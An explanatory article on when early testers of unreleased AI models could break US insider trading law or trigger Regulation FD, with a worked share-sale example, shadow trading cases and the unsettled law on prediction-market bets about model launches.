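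Some people could have traded before the leak. Anthropic confirmed to Fortune at the time that it was already testing the model with "early access customers" (quoted in Awesome Capital's *AI Disruption Back*, 2026). But these customers would have had to guess how investors would react. Analysts at the bank Berenberg thought the reported abilities were "not new in principle", and by late April Ramaswamy's *CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks Are Underappreciated AI Cybersecurity Bets* was recommending the shares that had just fallen. A tester who bet against CrowdStrike because the model was good at finding flaws would have lost money on launch day, when it was more useful to know who the partners were than what the model could do.

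The same may be true of the US government's secret list of trusted partners. If investors treat a place on the list as good news, officials and developers who have seen it know something that could move a company's share price. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirms that federal employees may not trade on nonpublic information they learn through their jobs.

### When a tester's trade is illegal

American law allows people to trade on better information than others have, as long as they didn't get it or use it improperly. *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, by Michael, Griswold and colleagues, sets out what makes a trade illegal: someone must buy or sell securities, such as shares, on the basis of material nonpublic information, breach a duty of trust or confidence by doing so, and act with intent to deceive. Information is material if it would matter to an investor, and nonpublic if it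 hasn't been widely released.

Under Rule 10b5-2 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a person who agrees to keep information confidential owes a duty of trust or confidence to whoever supplied it. But a promise of secrecy alone may not be enough for insider trading liability. In 2009 a federal judge dismissed the SEC's case against the investor Mark Cuban, holding that liability also required an agreement not to use the information. An appeals court revived the case without settling the question, and a jury later cleared him. Many AI testers have less room for this argument, because their contracts limit what they may do with the information as well as whom they may tell.

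Suppose a tester signs such a contract and tries an unreleased model on legal documents. The model finds 95 of 100 planted errors, while a listed software firm's best-selling product finds 60. The tester sells her 2,000 shares in the firm at $40 each. A month later the developer releases the model and the shares fall 10 per cent, so she has avoided a loss of $8,000.

She has made a sale, and the test result was secret. Whether it was material depends on how likely the release was and how much it would matter, since US courts weigh the two together when an event is uncertain:

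expected effect on the price = chance of release × fall if released

If she had reason to think the model had a 50 per cent chance of release and that release would cut the share price by 10 per cent, the expected fall was 5 per cent, which most investors would want to know about. One lucky answer from a half-trained snapshot would probably not be material. If the result was material and she knew she was breaking her agreement, she has very likely broken the law. She could have to give up the $8,000 and pay a civil penalty of up to $24,000, and in a serious case she could go to prison.

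Someone who trades on a developer's secret can be liable even if the shares are in another company. Lawyers call this shadow trading. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat liable for it. He had learned that his employer, a drug company, was about to be bought, and he invested in a similar company. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the current SEC may be less interested in such cases.

Small changes to the facts could change the answer. If she tells her brother and he sells, both could be liable if he knew she was breaking a confidence and she gained some personal benefit from telling him. If she keeps shares she had meant to sell, she is generally not liable because she hasn't traded. If she had wanted to sell anyway, to buy a house, she could still be liable, because under the SEC's rule it is enough that she was aware of the information when she sold. A programmer who reached the same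 conclusion from an anonymous model on OpenRouter, and had not promised secrecy, could probably sell without breaking insider trading law.

### Regulation FD and Anthropic's listing

Insider trading law mainly restricts the person who trades, while Regulation FD (Fair Disclosure) restricts the company that supplies the information. The SEC adopted it in 2000 to stop listed companies from giving important news to favoured analysts and investors first. If a company's senior officials, or staff who regularly deal with investors, deliberately give material nonpublic information to certain people, the company must publish it at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish the information promptly, normally within 24 hours or before the next day's trading begins, whichever is later.

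Anthropic has had to follow this rule since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. If an executive privately told a fund manager that the next Claude was far better than investors expected, Anthropic would probably have to make that information public.

Most early access falls outside the rule, which covers disclosure only to people such as brokers, investment advisers and fund managers, and to shareholders who could be expected to trade on the news. Hospitals, journalists and evaluators like METR would not normally count. But some of Anthropic's testers manage money. NBIM, which tested Opus 4.6, runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and JPMorgan Chase, a Glasswing partner, trades shares and advises investors on a large scale.

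Anthropic can still give such firms early access, because the rule exempts disclosure to anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. The firms don't have to promise not to trade, but anyone there who trades on what they learned risks an insider trading case. The usual solution is to keep the staff who test the model apart from those who trade or recommend shares. This separation matters at a bank like JPMorgan, whose analysts repeated their favourable ratings on CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks in April, when it was already a Glasswing partner, according to Smalera. There is no sign that the analysts had seen the model or its findings. Michael and colleagues add that a bank's barriers should cover its AI tools too, since an analyst could otherwise get confidential information by asking a model that has processed it.

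Because of the exemption, Regulation FD should make little difference to Anthropic's formal programmes, whose testers sign confidentiality agreements anyway. Informal previews are riskier. OpenAI was a private company when it showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates in 2022, but a listed developer that gave a large shareholder a similar demonstration would be wise to get a signed confidentiality agreement first.

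### Gaps in the law

Prediction markets are the least settled area. Prosecutors have relied partly on a ban on fraud in trading swaps, which are financial contracts whose payout can depend on an event. Spagnuolo's lawyers argue that his bets were ordinary gambling, that the United States has no authority over an Italian living in Switzerland, and that the search data had no commercial value to Google (Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026)). Courts are still working out when such bets count as swaps, according to Law360's *How 'Swap' Fight Underpins Prediction Market Enforcement*. The question is due to come up at the New York trial of a US soldier accused of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro (Tupikova (2026), in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*).

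Prosecutors can also charge wire fraud, which doesn't require a swap but does require a scheme to obtain money or property. *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, explains that prosecutors therefore stressed how much a coordinated launch of the search results was worth to Google. They could make the same argument about a model's release date. Debevoise advises companies to make sure their trading policies cover prediction markets and their definitions of confidential information cover product launches.

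Some supporters of prediction markets want insiders to trade, because their trades make prices more accurate. A software firm without early access might learn from Polymarket that a rival's supplier was about to release a model. But the insider's profit comes from other bettors, and a developer that saw its launch dates leak this way would probably tell fewer testers when to expect a release.

The ban on insider trading covers shares in private companies, although Regulation FD doesn't bind a developer that has never listed or registered its shares, such as OpenAI. People were trading Anthropic's shares months before it listed. In April, the prices reportedly valued the company at close to $600 billion, compared with $380 billion at its February funding round. A buyer who had tested Mythos Preview would have had a clear advantage over the seller.

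Neither set of rules applies to ordinary business decisions. The tester who saw a model beat the listed firm's product may not sell the firm's shares, but her employer could cancel a $500,000 contract with the firm without breaking securities law. It could also drop its own competing product or demand a lower price from the firm. Her agreement with the developer might forbid using the information in these ways, particularly if she is an external evaluator.
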